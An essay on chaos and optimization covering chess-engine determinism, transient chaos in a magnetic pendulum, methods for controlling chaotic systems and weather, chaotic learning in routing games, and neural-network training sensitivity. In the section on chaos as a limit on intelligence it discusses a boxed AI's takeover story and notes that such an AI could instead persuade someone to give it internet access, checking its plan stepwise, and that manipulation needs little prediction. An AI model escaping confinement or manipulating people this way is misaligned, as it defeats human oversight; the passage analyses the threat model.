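
#### The same engine twice

SPEC, an organisation that publishes tests of computer speed, uses the chess program Stockfish in one of them. According to SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, the test runs Stockfish on a single thread, meaning one stream of instructions, and checks the output against a list of expected results. This works because the single-threaded program does the same thing every time. Someone with a second copy could therefore run it to predict every move without knowing how to play chess.

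Predicting Stockfish's moves with a second copy of it is not a counterexample to Vinge's law, because the second copy's owner could also play as well as Stockfish by making the moves it gives. Arbital's version of the claim excludes such cases because it covers only predictions made without the help of a machine. A reader objected that a person could do all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper, and so predict its moves unaided.

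In principle, a person could predict Stockfish's moves by doing its calculations by hand. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) reports that Stockfish has to examine about 81,000 positions per move to match the strength of a version of Leela that examines 400. At one minute per position, which is optimistic for working through a neural network by hand, each move would take 56 days without sleep. The person would then be playing as well as Stockfish, at about six moves a year. An ordinary spectator lacks computation, which a cheap laptop can supply, but no computer can supply the missing digits in a measurement of the weather.

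#### Engines that differ from run to run

The best counterexample to this contrast is Stockfish running on several threads. The threads share a table of positions they have already examined, and tiny differences in timing change the order in which they fill it, which changes the course of the search. SPEC says that this happens in every leading program of this kind, that users are sometimes surprised to get a different best move from one run to the next, and that there is no limit to how far two runs can diverge.

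In the forum thread *stockfish different evaluation values* (2018), a user ran Stockfish twice on the same position with two CPU threads. The first run recommended d1 to f3 and rated the position at −0.52 pawns. The second recommended c1 to d2, at −0.50. An observer with an identical copy of the engine would match its ability but still could not be sure which move it would choose. To predict the move, the observer would need to know the timing of the CPU threads very precisely, which is the same problem as in a chaotic system.

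amchess (2023), in *Stockfish randomicity*, complained that this made it hard to test improvements to the engine. Another programmer replied that even the single-threaded version has "a kind of fake determinism", because changing the size of the table, or almost anything else, changes the moves. The same programmer considered the variation useful, since the only way to find out whether a change makes an engine stronger is to play thousands of different games.

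Stockfish plays strongly even when its moves vary. Its FAQ recommends using nearly all of a computer's threads to find the strongest move, and a copy cannot reproduce the engine's moves in that mode. According to the FAQ, the gap between Stockfish and human players is now too large to measure, because measuring it would require a human to play long enough to get at least a handful of wins and draws.

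A weaker engine can also be harder to predict than a stronger one. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) used a Stockfish setting that weakens the engine by adding a random bias to its choice among several moves. Someone with the full-strength engine would easily beat this version but could not predict its exact moves. Time limits can also cause variation. When Flick and colleagues gave the engine 10 milliseconds per move, the number of positions it examined depended on the hardware, so they fixed the number at 3,000 for later experiments.

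#### Solved games

Nobody can play tic-tac-toe better than a careful adult. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* therefore restricts the principle to "rich" domains, where the observer cannot make perfect decisions.

An observer as capable as the player can work out which moves are best, but can predict the player's move only when there is just one best move. *255168 ways of playing tic tac toe* describes a program that works through every possible continuation and then chooses at random among the best moves. All nine opening moves lead to a draw with perfect play, so even an observer who knows everything about the game can give each only a one in nine chance. If the opponent starts in a corner, the centre is the only reply that avoids a forced loss, so the observer can predict that the program will play there.

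Sources disagree about whether chess is rich. AISafety.info counts it as rich because there are too many lines of play to search. The Alignment Forum's definition of a *rich domain* also requires that the known rules leave open what a player might achieve, which excludes chess played strictly by its rules. AISafety.info's definition fits Vinge's law better, since no human can predict Stockfish's moves even when both sides keep to the rules. The stricter definition is useful for forecasting outcomes. The Alignment Forum points out that a player in the real world can bribe or drug an opponent, or rearrange the pieces when nobody is looking. Being certain that a real game of noughts and crosses will be drawn therefore requires assuming that neither player will do such things.

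### Before and after arrival

A trajectory of the Lorenz equations soon reaches the two wings of the attractor and never leaves them. Nearly all of its unpredictable motion happens after it arrives. In a chess game, the unpredictable moves come before checkmate, which ends the game.

The two forecasts therefore need different tests. One long Lorenz trajectory is enough to check the predicted share of time spent in each region, because the trajectory keeps returning to all of them. Checking the odds that Kasparov wins takes many games, because each game ends with a single result.

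Some optimizers keep working after they reach their target. A thermostat keeps switching the heating on and off after the room reaches 20°C, so in this respect it is more like a strange attractor than a chess player.

#### Chaos that comes to an end

In transient chaos, a trajectory moves chaotically for a while and then settles into something simpler. Because the chaos ends, such motion is a closer counterpart to a chess game than the Lorenz attractor is. In the Lorenz equations with ρ = 20, for example, many trajectories wander between the wings before they end in steady convection.

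A pendulum over three magnets shows the same thing on a tabletop. Motter, Gruiz and colleagues (2013), in *Doubly Transient Chaos*, analysed an iron bob that hangs above the centre of a triangle with an identical magnet at each corner. If x and y give the bob's horizontal position, its equation of motion in the x direction is

d²x/dt² = −ω²x − c·dx/dt + Σ (xᵢ − x)/Dᵢ³

and the equation for y has the same form. The first term is gravity, which pulls the bob back towards the centre, and the second is air resistance. The sum adds up the pull of the three magnets, where xᵢ is the position of magnet i and Dᵢ is its distance from the bob. Motter and colleagues mostly used ω = 0.5 and c = 0.2, with triangle sides of length 1 and the bob 0.3 above the plane of the magnets.

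Air resistance drains the bob's energy and nothing replaces it, so the bob always comes to rest, wherever it starts. It almost always stops close to one of the magnets. (A bob released exactly at a balance point between them could stay there, but the slightest push would send it off.) Predicting which magnet is much harder. *Variations on chaos in physics* (2016) explains how to map the outcomes by releasing the bob at rest from each point above the table and colouring that point red, green or blue according to the magnet where the bob stops. In parts of the map the colours are so finely mixed that a tiny shift in the starting point changes the result.

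Motter and colleagues simulated 20,000 pairs of trajectories that started close together but ended at different magnets. As the trajectories in a pair separated, the distance between them grew at an average rate of 0.68, doubling about once per time unit. The bob's energy fell at a rate of about 0.16, so it took 4.3 time units to halve. In that time, a small error grew about 19-fold.

The chaos also dies out unusually fast. In ordinary transient chaos, the trajectories that are still wandering settle at a constant rate. For the logistic map with r = 4.0001, for instance, about one in 300 escapes at each step, no matter how many steps have gone by. For the pendulum, the settling rate itself grows exponentially, and the fraction of trajectories still unsettled at time t is roughly

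P(t) ~ exp[−(κ₀/γ)·e^(γt)]

where κ₀ sets the initial rate and γ is how fast the rate grows. With the usual air resistance, γ was 0.43, so the settling rate doubled every 1.6 time units. With half as much air resistance γ was 0.21, and with twice as much it was 0.56.

As a result, the map of the magnets only looks fractal. *Basins of Attraction* (2025) describes how the pattern breaks up when magnified enough. At that scale, measuring the start ten times more precisely cuts the number of uncertain starts nearly tenfold, as it would if the boundary between the basins were smooth. Motter and colleagues warn that this happens only at extremely small scales, so it is little help with a real pendulum. They call the motion doubly transient because the bob wanders only for a time, and the set of states that guides its wandering is also temporary.

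When Kasparov plays a much weaker opponent, his win corresponds to the bob coming to rest, and the final board position corresponds to the magnet where it stops. In both cases the details become easier to forecast near the end. Once the bob has too little energy to move from one magnet to another, an observer knows where it will stop, and spectators can often see who will win a chess game before a player resigns. On the Lorenz attractor, forecasting gets no easier with time.

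When Kasparov plays an equal, the result of the game is more like which magnet the bob finishes at. The magnets are identical, so an observer who knows nothing about how the bob started can only give each magnet a one in three chance. Someone who wanted the bob to finish at the red magnet could carry it there from anywhere on the table.

### Obstacles on the way

Flint's simplest example of an optimizing system is a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. If someone moves the ball to another part of the slope, it still rolls to the bottom. But if someone builds a barrier across the slope, the ball gets stuck behind it. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, and the robot lifts the ball over the barrier.

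Moving the ball changes the system's state, while building a barrier changes the landscape, which is the rule that determines how the state changes. The definition of an attractor covers only one fixed landscape, but a capable agent can often reach the same target in many landscapes, including some it has never encountered.

The psychologist William James (1890), in *The Principles of Psychology*, illustrated the difference by comparing Romeo with iron filings. The filings fly towards a magnet, and Romeo moves towards Juliet in just as straight a line if nothing is in the way. When a card covers the magnet, the filings press against it and never go round it, whereas Romeo climbs over a wall built between him and Juliet or finds another way to reach her. James made the same comparison between air bubbles, which stay trapped in an upturned jar of water, and a frog, which swims back down and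 escapes round the rim. He described the frog's behaviour as "the fixed end, the varying means" and took the pursuit of ends by chosen means as the mark of a mind.

A pane of glass between the pendulum and a magnet would have the same effect as the card. The bob would come to rest against the glass if the magnet pulled it hard enough.

James's other examples show that an animal may not need much of a mind to get round an obstacle. Frogs without cerebral hemispheres often escaped from under the glass too. When an experimenter put acid on a headless frog's right knee, the frog wiped it off with its right foot. After the experimenter amputated that foot, the frog often used the left one. James reports that the movements of a frog with only its spinal cord intact are almost as regular as those of a jumping-jack, although the physiologists Pflüger and Lewes took the switch of feet as evidence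 of purpose. A mechanism with one spare response can deal with one kind of obstacle, so a single detour is weak evidence of a general ability to find detours.

#### Attractors that survive and agents that break

Some attractors also survive large changes to the landscape. The pendulum will come to rest whatever the number or strength of the magnets, and even with a wall across the table, as long as there is some friction and nothing adds energy. Tucker proved that the Lorenz attractor survives any small enough change to its equations.

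The pendulum's robustness depends on how broadly its target is defined. "At rest somewhere" includes the bob behind the wall as well as the bob beside a magnet. If the target is "at rest beside the red magnet", moving another magnet can change where the bob ends up from many starting points. The Lorenz attractor is a narrower target, but it moves when the equations change. The robot still steers the ball to the same place after the landscape changes, which neither the pendulum nor the fluid can do.

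Very capable agents can still be brittle. Stockfish can reply to any legal move, and it also plays Fischer Random chess, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. But according to its FAQ, the official version supports no variants beyond this kind of shuffling, so other programmers have had to write separate versions, such as Fairy-Stockfish, for games with different rules. An illegal position can make Stockfish crash. A club player is far weaker at chess but copes with more changes to the game. If told that pawns may now advance only one square at a time, the player can start playing at once, though probably not well.

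Cutting a wire or changing one bit in an important part of its memory may disable the robot in the valley. Flint notes that a microscopic change can make the ball with the robot fail in more ways than the ball alone. A tree is tougher than either in this respect. If someone cuts it down at the base, it may grow a new trunk, since no single part of the tree controls its growth.

#### Changing the target

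A microscopic change can also give the robot a new target set and leave it as good as before at getting there. Flint calls this property retargetability. For example, if someone reverses a sign in the robot's calculations, it will carry the ball to the highest point in the valley instead of the lowest. The ball alone is not retargetable, because sending it somewhere else would require reshaping the valley. A tree is in between, because someone would have to change the genetic code in all its cells at once to make it grow leaves of another shape.

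Flint's definition treats the robot's memory as part of the whole system's state, so two states that differ in a single bit can lead to opposite destinations. By contrast, a tiny change to the state of the Lorenz system alters only the path, as does moving the ball in the valley a little.

For a forecaster, a small mistake about the goal can be worse than a large mistake about the position of the ball. If the forecaster has the sign of the goal wrong, the robot's skill makes the forecast worse, because a clumsy robot might drop the ball and let it roll to the bottom, while a skilful one will get it to the top. Only a few particular small changes to the robot and the valley reverse where the ball ends up, and most make no difference. Near a fractal basin boundary, by contrast, a small shift in almost any direction may change the destination.

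Retargetability is not a sign of intelligence, since anyone can retarget a thermostat by turning its dial from 20°C to 25°C. A capable agent can also be hard to retarget. Engineers could store the robot's goal in three places and have the robot follow the majority, so that changing one copy would have no effect. Nobody knows of a single brain cell that could be changed to make Kasparov play to lose, but a large enough bribe might do it without making him any worse at chess.

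## Steering a chaotic system

Chaos makes any plan to turn a hurricane away from a city unreliable, because nobody can work out in detail what an action will lead to a month later. It also lets a small push have a large effect, because the push grows as fast as a small error does. Which of these matters more depends mainly on whether engineers can keep measuring the result and correcting it.

### Chaos as a limit on intelligence

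Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, question the assumption that a superintelligence would far outperform humans at almost everything. By a superintelligence they mean a mind with unlimited thinking power that still has to obey the laws of physics. A task leaves such a mind little room to improve on humans if people already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or if it is so hard that nobody can do it well. They argue that chaos makes many tasks hard in this way:

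1. Every measurement leaves some uncertainty, and thermal and quantum effects mean that nobody can remove all of it.
2. In a chaotic system the uncertainty grows exponentially, so better measurements extend a forecast only a little.
3. Detailed forecasts of the system therefore fail after a limited time, however intelligent the forecaster.
4. Planning depends on forecasting what each possible action would lead to.
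5. Skill at tasks that depend on such forecasts therefore has a low ceiling.

Their main example is the weather, where they put the limit of forecasting at about ten days. That figure now looks low. Paul (2026), in *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast*, reports on a model that may more than quadruple it. But the argument requires only that the limit be finite, so a longer one would not refute it.

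Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might still forecast the statistics of a chaotic system better than we can, although even the statistics may be unpredictable if the system has several attractors or its conditions keep changing.

The argument works best against long and delicate plans. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page by AI Impacts, the research group that published the essay, describes a story people tell about an AI shut in a box. The AI says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, which starts a chain of events that ends with nanofactories able to kill everyone. Chaos makes this plan impossible because some event in the chain will depend on details the AI could not have known. According to the page, few people's worries about AI rest on this story.

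### Plans that need no impossible forecast

Most critics reject the fourth step, and Heninger's own example of pinball shows why. Nobody can predict the ball's path for more than about a dozen bounces between the disks, yet some people are much better at the game than others. Heninger explains that professionals keep the ball out of the chaotic part of the table as much as they can. They catch it with a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to the flipper.

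Heninger takes this as support for the argument, since the professionals' skill lies where the ball is predictable. One critic replied that it refutes the claim about skill. The calculation limits how many bounces anyone can forecast, not how many points anyone can score, and a player who keeps using the ramp would score just as well if the limit were 1,200 bounces. The critic is right about the score, though Heninger also objects in a footnote that this way of playing is rather boring.

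A planner can do the same outside pinball by choosing plans that work whatever the chaotic part of the world does. People who want to stay dry next year build a roof instead of trying to forecast each day's rain. A capable AI could likewise discard any plan that required an impossible forecast. The AI in the box would have no reason to rely on your tone of voice if it could persuade someone to give it an internet connection, checking at each stage whether its plan was working.

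Another objection is that the argument proves too much. People also live among chaotic systems and need forecasts to plan, so the same reasoning seems to show that they could never achieve much either, yet they have travelled to the Moon. Heninger and Johnson can answer that they claim limits only for some tasks. But the argument then leaves open how far a superintelligence could surpass people at the others. To show that the gap must be small, one would have to establish that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world.

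Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have proposed that humans with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because intelligence helps less with long-term goals. AI Impacts considers this unlikely, since people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

### When nothing can be corrected

Critics also argue that controlling a system requires less knowledge of it than predicting it does. Someone balancing a broom on one hand cannot forecast which way it will tip in a minute, but only has to see which way it is tipping now. The plasma in a fusion reactor is far less stable, and the systems that confine it succeed through speed rather than sophistication. A controller can partly make up for poor forecasts by reacting faster or pushing harder.

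AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) accepts that people can control some chaotic systems under two conditions. The controller must be able to push the system in the same ways as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies, and must do so faster than the Lyapunov time, the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. For the Lorenz equations, the Lyapunov time is 1.1 time units.

Heninger's argument holds where these conditions fail. In the discussion of a post by Van Nostrand and Altair on the uses of chaos theory, a programmer describes a trebuchet designed by a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection. The best design threw very efficiently in simulation, but relied on exact timing after several swings of a double pendulum. The programmer knew at once that nobody could build it. A real machine never starts from exactly the right position,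 and nothing corrects the arm once it is moving, so even a superintelligent engineer would have to choose another design.

The same programmer recognised a popular video as fake because it showed black and white balls tumbling into a heap and forming a smiling face, which nobody could achieve however carefully they dropped the balls.

The human brain may be another such case. According to AI Impacts, small differences in neural activity can grow large in less than a second. If chaos at every scale amplifies the random motion of atoms until it affects behaviour, complete control would require atomic-scale corrections inside the brain. If the randomness averages out at some intermediate scale, the disturbances that affect behaviour come from outside the brain, where someone else might control them. AI Impacts finds evidence of both chaotic and regular activity at nearly every scale, so it cannot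 tell which possibility is right.

Heninger and Johnson infer that people may be harder to manipulate than some writers on AI assume. This is reasonable for precise, long-term control, but most manipulation requires much less. A swindler who wants a victim to transfer money doesn't have to predict the victim's every thought, and can try again if the first approach fails.

### Holding a system on an unstable cycle

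In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method for controlling chaos with small corrections. It uses the unstable cycles that a chaotic attractor contains. Since a trajectory exactly on one of them would follow it unaided, the controller only has to cancel the errors that carry the system away. The method has five steps:

1. Choose an unstable cycle, or an unstable steady state, whose behaviour is desirable.
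2. Find out how fast deviations from it grow, and how far a small change in one of the system's constants shifts the next state.
3. Wait until the trajectory comes close to the cycle, as a typical chaotic trajectory eventually will.
4. Change the constant slightly, so that the next state falls on the cycle or on a path that leads to it.
5. Measure the new deviation and correct again, for as long as the control is to last.

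The logistic map with r = 3.9 is a simple case. Its steady state is the value of x for which rx(1 − x) = x, which gives x = 1 − 1/r, or 0.7436. The slope of the map there is 2 − r, or −1.9, so a small deviation nearly doubles at each step and changes sign. Raising r by a small amount Δr raises the next value by x(1 − x)·Δr, or 0.1907·Δr. If δ is the present deviation, then

next deviation ≈ −1.9·δ + 0.1907·Δr

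This is zero when Δr is about 9.97 times δ. Suppose x is 0.005 too high. If r stays at 3.9, the deviation becomes −0.0096 after one step and about 0.018 after two. If the controller instead raises r by 0.05 for one step, the next deviation is only −0.0002. It is not exactly zero because the formula ignores the curve of the map. A second correction of about −0.002 reduces the deviation to less than a millionth. From then on, the controller only has to cancel new disturbances.

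The drawback is that the controller must wait for x to come close to the steady state. If r may change by at most 0.05, the controller can act only when x is within 0.005 of the steady state. For r = 4, there is an exact formula for the long-run share of time that a typical trajectory spends in any interval, and the trajectory enters a window of this width about once every 136 steps. The wait for r = 3.9 should be of the same order. Halving the largest permitted change in r doubles the wait.

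This method requires no forecast more than one step ahead. The controller doesn't need the equations, because it can estimate the slope and the effect of r from past measurements.

The controller needs to adjust something that affects the deviation. *Controlling Chaos using an Exponential Control* applies a different method to the Lorenz equations with ρ = 60, where all three steady states are unstable, and reports that making ρ or β depend on the system's state could hold the fluid in steady convection, but adjusting σ could not. No version of the method could keep the fluid motionless.

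Something similar may happen in animals. AI Impacts describes experiments in which neurons in a rabbit's olfactory bulb, which processes smells, normally fired chaotically. When the rabbit encountered a smell it had learned, the firing became periodic and seemed to follow one of the attractor's unstable cycles, with a different cycle for each smell.

### Reaching a distant state quickly

Also in 1990, Troy Shinbrot and co-authors, including the three inventors of the first method, showed how to use chaos to reach a chosen state quickly, a technique called targeting. The map that multiplies a number by ten and drops the whole-number part illustrates how it works.

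Suppose the state is 0.314159265… and the goal is to reach 0.777. Left alone, the state will be 0.265… after six steps. If the controller first changes it to 0.314159777…, a push of about half a millionth, it will be 0.777… after six steps. A push a thousand times weaker would take three steps longer. Without a push, a typical trajectory comes within 0.001 of the target only about once every 500 steps.

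The horizon formula gives the corresponding time for other systems when the size of the push replaces the initial error. Targeting can also shorten the wait in the method of Ott and colleagues. In the logistic map with r = 4, differences double at each step on average, so a range of pushes 0.0001 wide spreads over the whole interval in about 13 steps. One of those pushes should therefore bring the trajectory to the steady state in far fewer than 136 steps.

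However, the controller in the decimal example had to know the first nine digits of the state. With only six, it would not have known what the push had to change, so it could not have chosen the right one. A controller therefore cannot use a single push to steer the system further ahead than it can forecast. Heninger's limit applies in full to a single push, but the controller can get around it by measuring and pushing again before the error grows too large.

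### Keeping the Lorenz system on one wing

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tested how well this works when the controller has only poor measurements. One simulation of the Lorenz equations stood in for nature, and the controller had to keep it on one wing of the attractor. Instead of its true state, the controller received a measurement of all three variables every 0.08 time units, with a typical error of 1.4 in each. It combined these measurements with forecasts to estimate the state to within about 0.32.

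After each measurement, the controller ran three forecasts from slightly different states, usually for four circuits around a wing, or about three time units. If all three stayed on the chosen wing, it did nothing. If any crossed over, it pushed the system at each of the next seven time steps. It calculated the push's direction from the difference between a forecast that crossed and one that stayed.

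Miyoshi and Sun ran each version of the experiment 40 times, with each run lasting 80 time units, or just over 100 circuits. A run counted as a success only if nature stayed on the same wing throughout.

| Size of each push | Successes, all variables measured | Successes, only x measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| 0.03 | 39 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| 0.05 | 39 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| 0.1 | 33 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
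| 0.5 | 21 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

Pushes of 0.05 were about a sixth the size of the controller's error in estimating the state, which was 0.32. By the horizon formula, an error of that size grows to 10 in about 3.8 time units, so the controller could not have forecast an uncontrolled trajectory for longer than that. It still kept the system on one wing of the attractor for 80 time units.

Stronger pushes did worse because the controller often reacted to false alarms. An unnecessary push did no harm when it was small, but a push of 0.5 is as large as the distance the state covers in one time step, so it could do harm. Small pushes often failed to prevent a crossing by themselves, but their effects added up. When Miyoshi and Sun left out the pushes that had not changed the outcome on their own, control became much less reliable.

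Measuring only x made the controller's estimate of the state almost three times worse but its control slightly better. One possible reason is that its forecasts then differed more from each other and gave earlier warning of a crossing. Control still depended on forecasting, and the success rate was very low when the forecasts covered less than two and a half circuits.

*Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (Sawada, 2024) improved on this by using all the forecasts to calculate the smallest push that would achieve the goal. With suitable settings, the system stayed on one wing throughout a run of about 1,700 circuits. The method worked even with forecasts of only 0.1 time units, but it then needed stronger pushes because their effects had less time to grow before the controller evaluated them. With one unsuitable combination of settings, the pushes drove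 the system off the attractor.

### From three variables to the weather

The atmosphere has far more variables than the Lorenz equations, and nobody can push most of them. Researchers have moved gradually towards controlling it. *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) used small pushes to avoid extreme values in a larger toy system. *Targeted Adaptive Chaos Control of Regimes and Eddy Strength* (2025) uses the local rate of error growth to decide when to push.

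*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) tested a controller on a simulated cyclone in a realistic weather model with a grid of 5-kilometre squares. Relying on noisy measurements and one-hour forecasts, the controller removed water vapour from the lowest layer of air once an hour for three days. The experiment had six versions, which differed in how much of the area the controller could change, and the cyclone weakened in five of them. Removing vapour was most effective about 250 km from the cyclone's centre, where drier air weakened the thunderstorms around the eye.

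Each intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with about 100,000 in an earlier proposal to cool the sea. But the required drying was equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25 to 50 per cent, in places that changed from hour to hour. Sawada and colleagues present their method as a way to search for useful interventions, not as evidence that anyone can control a cyclone.

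They also criticise most earlier simulations, which compared a storm with and without a push from exactly the same starting state and treated the difference as the effect of the intervention. A real controller doesn't know the exact state and cannot tell which small push will help. The objection also limits what one can conclude from *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026), which finds small changes to the starting state that move a typhoon's forecast track by more than 1,400 km in five days. This shows how sensitive the track is, but a controller would also have to know the real atmosphere well enough to find such a change in time.

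In *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, Huang, Liu and Lall (2026) propose using the weather's sensitivity to small changes to prevent or weaken disasters. In experiments with Aurora, a machine-learned weather model, small pushes several days ahead kept a hurricane from making landfall at a major city and weakened a spell of extreme cold. These results are uncertain because Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that machine-learned models misrepresent how small errors grow. It is also uncertain how the pushes would be made. Lapointe (2026), in *Wild New Study Claims We Can Nudge Hurricanes Away From Land*, reports that they might come from cloud seeding, which Project Stormfury tried on hurricanes from 1962 to 1981 without establishing that it weakened them.

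A Japanese research programme aims to reduce the intensity of heavy rain by 2050, according to *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026). Researchers may have to accept less than the complete control they achieve in toy systems. *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems* (2026) argues that a reasonable goal is to stop errors from growing in one region for a limited time. Even that works better for some target trajectories than others, because errors keep arriving from outside the region.

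### A different destination

Control can change the long-run forecast as well as the path. Without control, a typical trajectory of the Lorenz equations spends half its time with x positive, wherever it starts. Under Sawada's controller, x was always positive. With the longest forecasts, x stayed between 6.5 and 10.5, and the motion settled into a regular cycle around the steady state at 8.5. A forecaster who knew the equations perfectly but didn't know about the controller would get the destination wrong. As with Kasparov, the forecaster would need to know the controller's goal and whether it could achieve it.

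Controllers can also preserve chaos. With ρ = 20, almost every uncontrolled trajectory ends in steady convection, but *Partial control of chaos* (2018) shows that small pushes can keep it wandering between the wings. *Dynamics tuning with reservoir computer control* (2026) describes a controller that keeps the Lorenz-96 system close to its original attractor after its driving force is weakened or strengthened. Without control, the weaker force would have led to a regular cycle and the stronger one to a much larger attractor. Lorenz's fluid has no process that preserves its attractor in this way when the heating changes.

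Control may affect some parts of the distribution much more than others. *Closed-loop adaptive control of extreme events in a turbulent flow* (Farazmand and Sapsis, 2019) describes a controller that acts only when it predicts an extreme event. The flow remains chaotic and its ordinary states are unchanged, but extreme events become rarer. A forecast based on the uncontrolled flow would still be accurate for most of the distribution, but would overestimate how often the damaging extreme events occur.

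How long such a change lasts depends on the attractors. If Sawada's controller stopped, the trajectory would soon visit both wings again, and the probability of finding x positive would return to one half. In a system with two attractors, the controller may only have to act until the state is safely in the right basin. *Controlling systems that drift through a tipping point* (2014) found that the most effective pushes for this were 3.3 to 9.8 times as large as the system's random disturbances.

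## Optimization processes whose own path is chaotic

Sawada's controller used small corrections to stabilize a chaotic system, but large corrections can make a stable system chaotic. An optimizer whose steps are too large overshoots its target, then overshoots again on the way back, and may never settle. When the optimizer's path becomes chaotic, we can check directly which parts of the result remain predictable.

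### Drivers who all change road at once

Suppose that many commuters choose between two roads each morning, and that the travel time on each road is proportional to its traffic. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens when the drivers learn from experience. If N is the total traffic and x is the share on the first road, the travel times are αNx on the first road and βN(1 − x) on the second, in units that make α + β = 1. The times are equal when x = β. Nobody can then gain by switching, so this split, written b in the paper, is the equilibrium. It also has the lowest total travel time of any split.

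The drivers follow a standard learning rule called multiplicative weights. Each day they multiply their probability of choosing a road by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that road's latest cost, then rescale the two probabilities so that they add up to one. The learning rate ε determines how strongly one bad day affects the next choice. For the whole population, the rule is

x → x / [x + (1 − x)·e^(a(x − b))], with a = N·ln(1/(1 − ε))

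If x is above b, it falls, and if it is below b, it rises. Each driver reacts sensibly, but they all react at once, and when a is large, so many switch that the other road becomes congested. Near the equilibrium, each day's update multiplies a small deviation by 1 − ab(1 − b), so the equilibrium is unstable once a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)). For b = 0.7, this threshold is about 9.5. Lowering the learning rate raises the amount of traffic needed to cause instability but does not prevent it. With ε = 0.01, the equilibrium becomes unstable when N passes about 948.

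If the roads are equally good (b = 0.5), the traffic then settles into a two-day cycle and never becomes chaotic, however large N is. For any other b, enough traffic produces Li–Yorke chaos, in which there is an uncountable set of starting splits, any two of which keep coming arbitrarily close together and then separating. In simulations with b = 0.7, Chotibut and colleagues saw the steady split change to a two-day cycle, then a four-day cycle, and finally a chaotic attractor.

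Li–Yorke chaos does not guarantee that typical traffic is chaotic, because the uncountable set it requires may have zero length. For example, with b = 0.7 and a = 20, the map is Li–Yorke chaotic, but nearly every starting point settles into a three-day cycle in which about 12.9, 99.99 and 97.1 per cent of drivers take the first road on successive days.

The average over those three days is 70 per cent, exactly the equilibrium share. Chotibut and colleagues show that for every a, and every start with some drivers on each road, the long-run average of x is b, whether the traffic is steady, periodic or chaotic.

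To see why, let y = ln((1 − x)/x). The learning rule raises y by a(x − b) each day, so over T days y changes by a times the sum of the daily deviations from b. Since x never gets arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, y stays within fixed limits. The sum of the deviations is therefore bounded too, so their average over T days tends to zero as T grows. A similar argument linked the averages of xy and z in the Lorenz equations.

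Cost behaves differently because it depends on how widely the traffic varies. If Var(x) is the long-run average of (x − b)², then

average total cost / equilibrium cost = 1 + Var(x)/(b(1 − b))

In the three-day cycle, the drivers' cost is about 1.78 times the equilibrium cost. With two equally good roads and a = 20, the share of drivers on the first road alternates between 0.7 and 99.3 per cent. Each road carries half the traffic on average, yet the cost is 1.97 times the equilibrium cost, close to the maximum of 2.

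These drivers' trips take so long because nearly all of them are on the crowded road each day. A driver who always took the same road would average only the equilibrium travel time. A planner could therefore forecast the average traffic on both roads perfectly and still be wrong about the travel time by a factor of almost two. To forecast the travel time, the planner would need the whole distribution of x. That distribution may depend on where the system starts, since Chotibut and colleagues find that the system can have several attractors with different average travel times.

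Chotibut and colleagues report that even if drivers react less strongly as they gain experience, the chaotic period can last arbitrarily long when there are many drivers, and slowly growing traffic can make it permanent. They extend the results on chaos to more than two roads and to drivers who differ from one another. The model leaves out real commuters' habits and their access to traffic reports.

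### Training runs that end in different places

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Two training runs normally differ because they start from different random weights and use the training examples in a different order.

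Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed this randomness to see what a single small change would do. They trained ResNet-20, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. At a chosen moment they copied the network, slightly changed the copy's weights, and trained both versions on the same examples in the same order. They then compared the results in four ways:

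1. The distance between the two sets of weights.
2. The loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises on a straight line from one set of weights to the other. A barrier means that the two networks ended in different valleys of the loss.
3. The barrier after reordering one network's neurons to match the other's, because swapping neurons can change the weights without changing what the network computes.
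4. The difference in how the two networks represent the same images in a late layer.

Changing a single weight at the start of training sent the two versions into different valleys. The same small changes had much less effect when Kwok and colleagues made them only 0.5 per cent of the way through training. After the halfway point, only very large changes, about a tenth the size of the initial weights, produced a barrier between the two versions. Reordering the neurons did not remove the barriers, so the networks were probably not the same solution in a different order.

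The altered copies nevertheless finished with almost identical scores. In the standard version of the experiment, they classified 89 per cent of test images correctly and had a training loss of 0.13, with a spread of only 0.01. Across eight versions, accuracy was between 88 and 90 per cent. Kwok and colleagues chose the length of training in each version so that the average loss would fall below 0.15. This helps explain why results are similar across versions, but not why they are similar within one version, where all runs had the same length.

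Two networks with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Kwok and colleagues averaged the outputs of the original and the altered copy, and found that the combination was more accurate when the two networks' representations differed more. This pattern did not hold for one of the larger vision models they tested. Averaging can improve accuracy only if the networks give different answers. So for this training recipe, a forecaster can closely predict the final loss and accuracy, but not the weights or all of the answers.

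The name "butterfly effect" fits only partly. The distance between the two versions grew during training, but not exponentially, so the horizon formula for chaotic systems does not apply. The sensitivity also fades, as it does for the pendulum over three magnets, which becomes predictable as it loses energy, but not for the Lorenz attractor.

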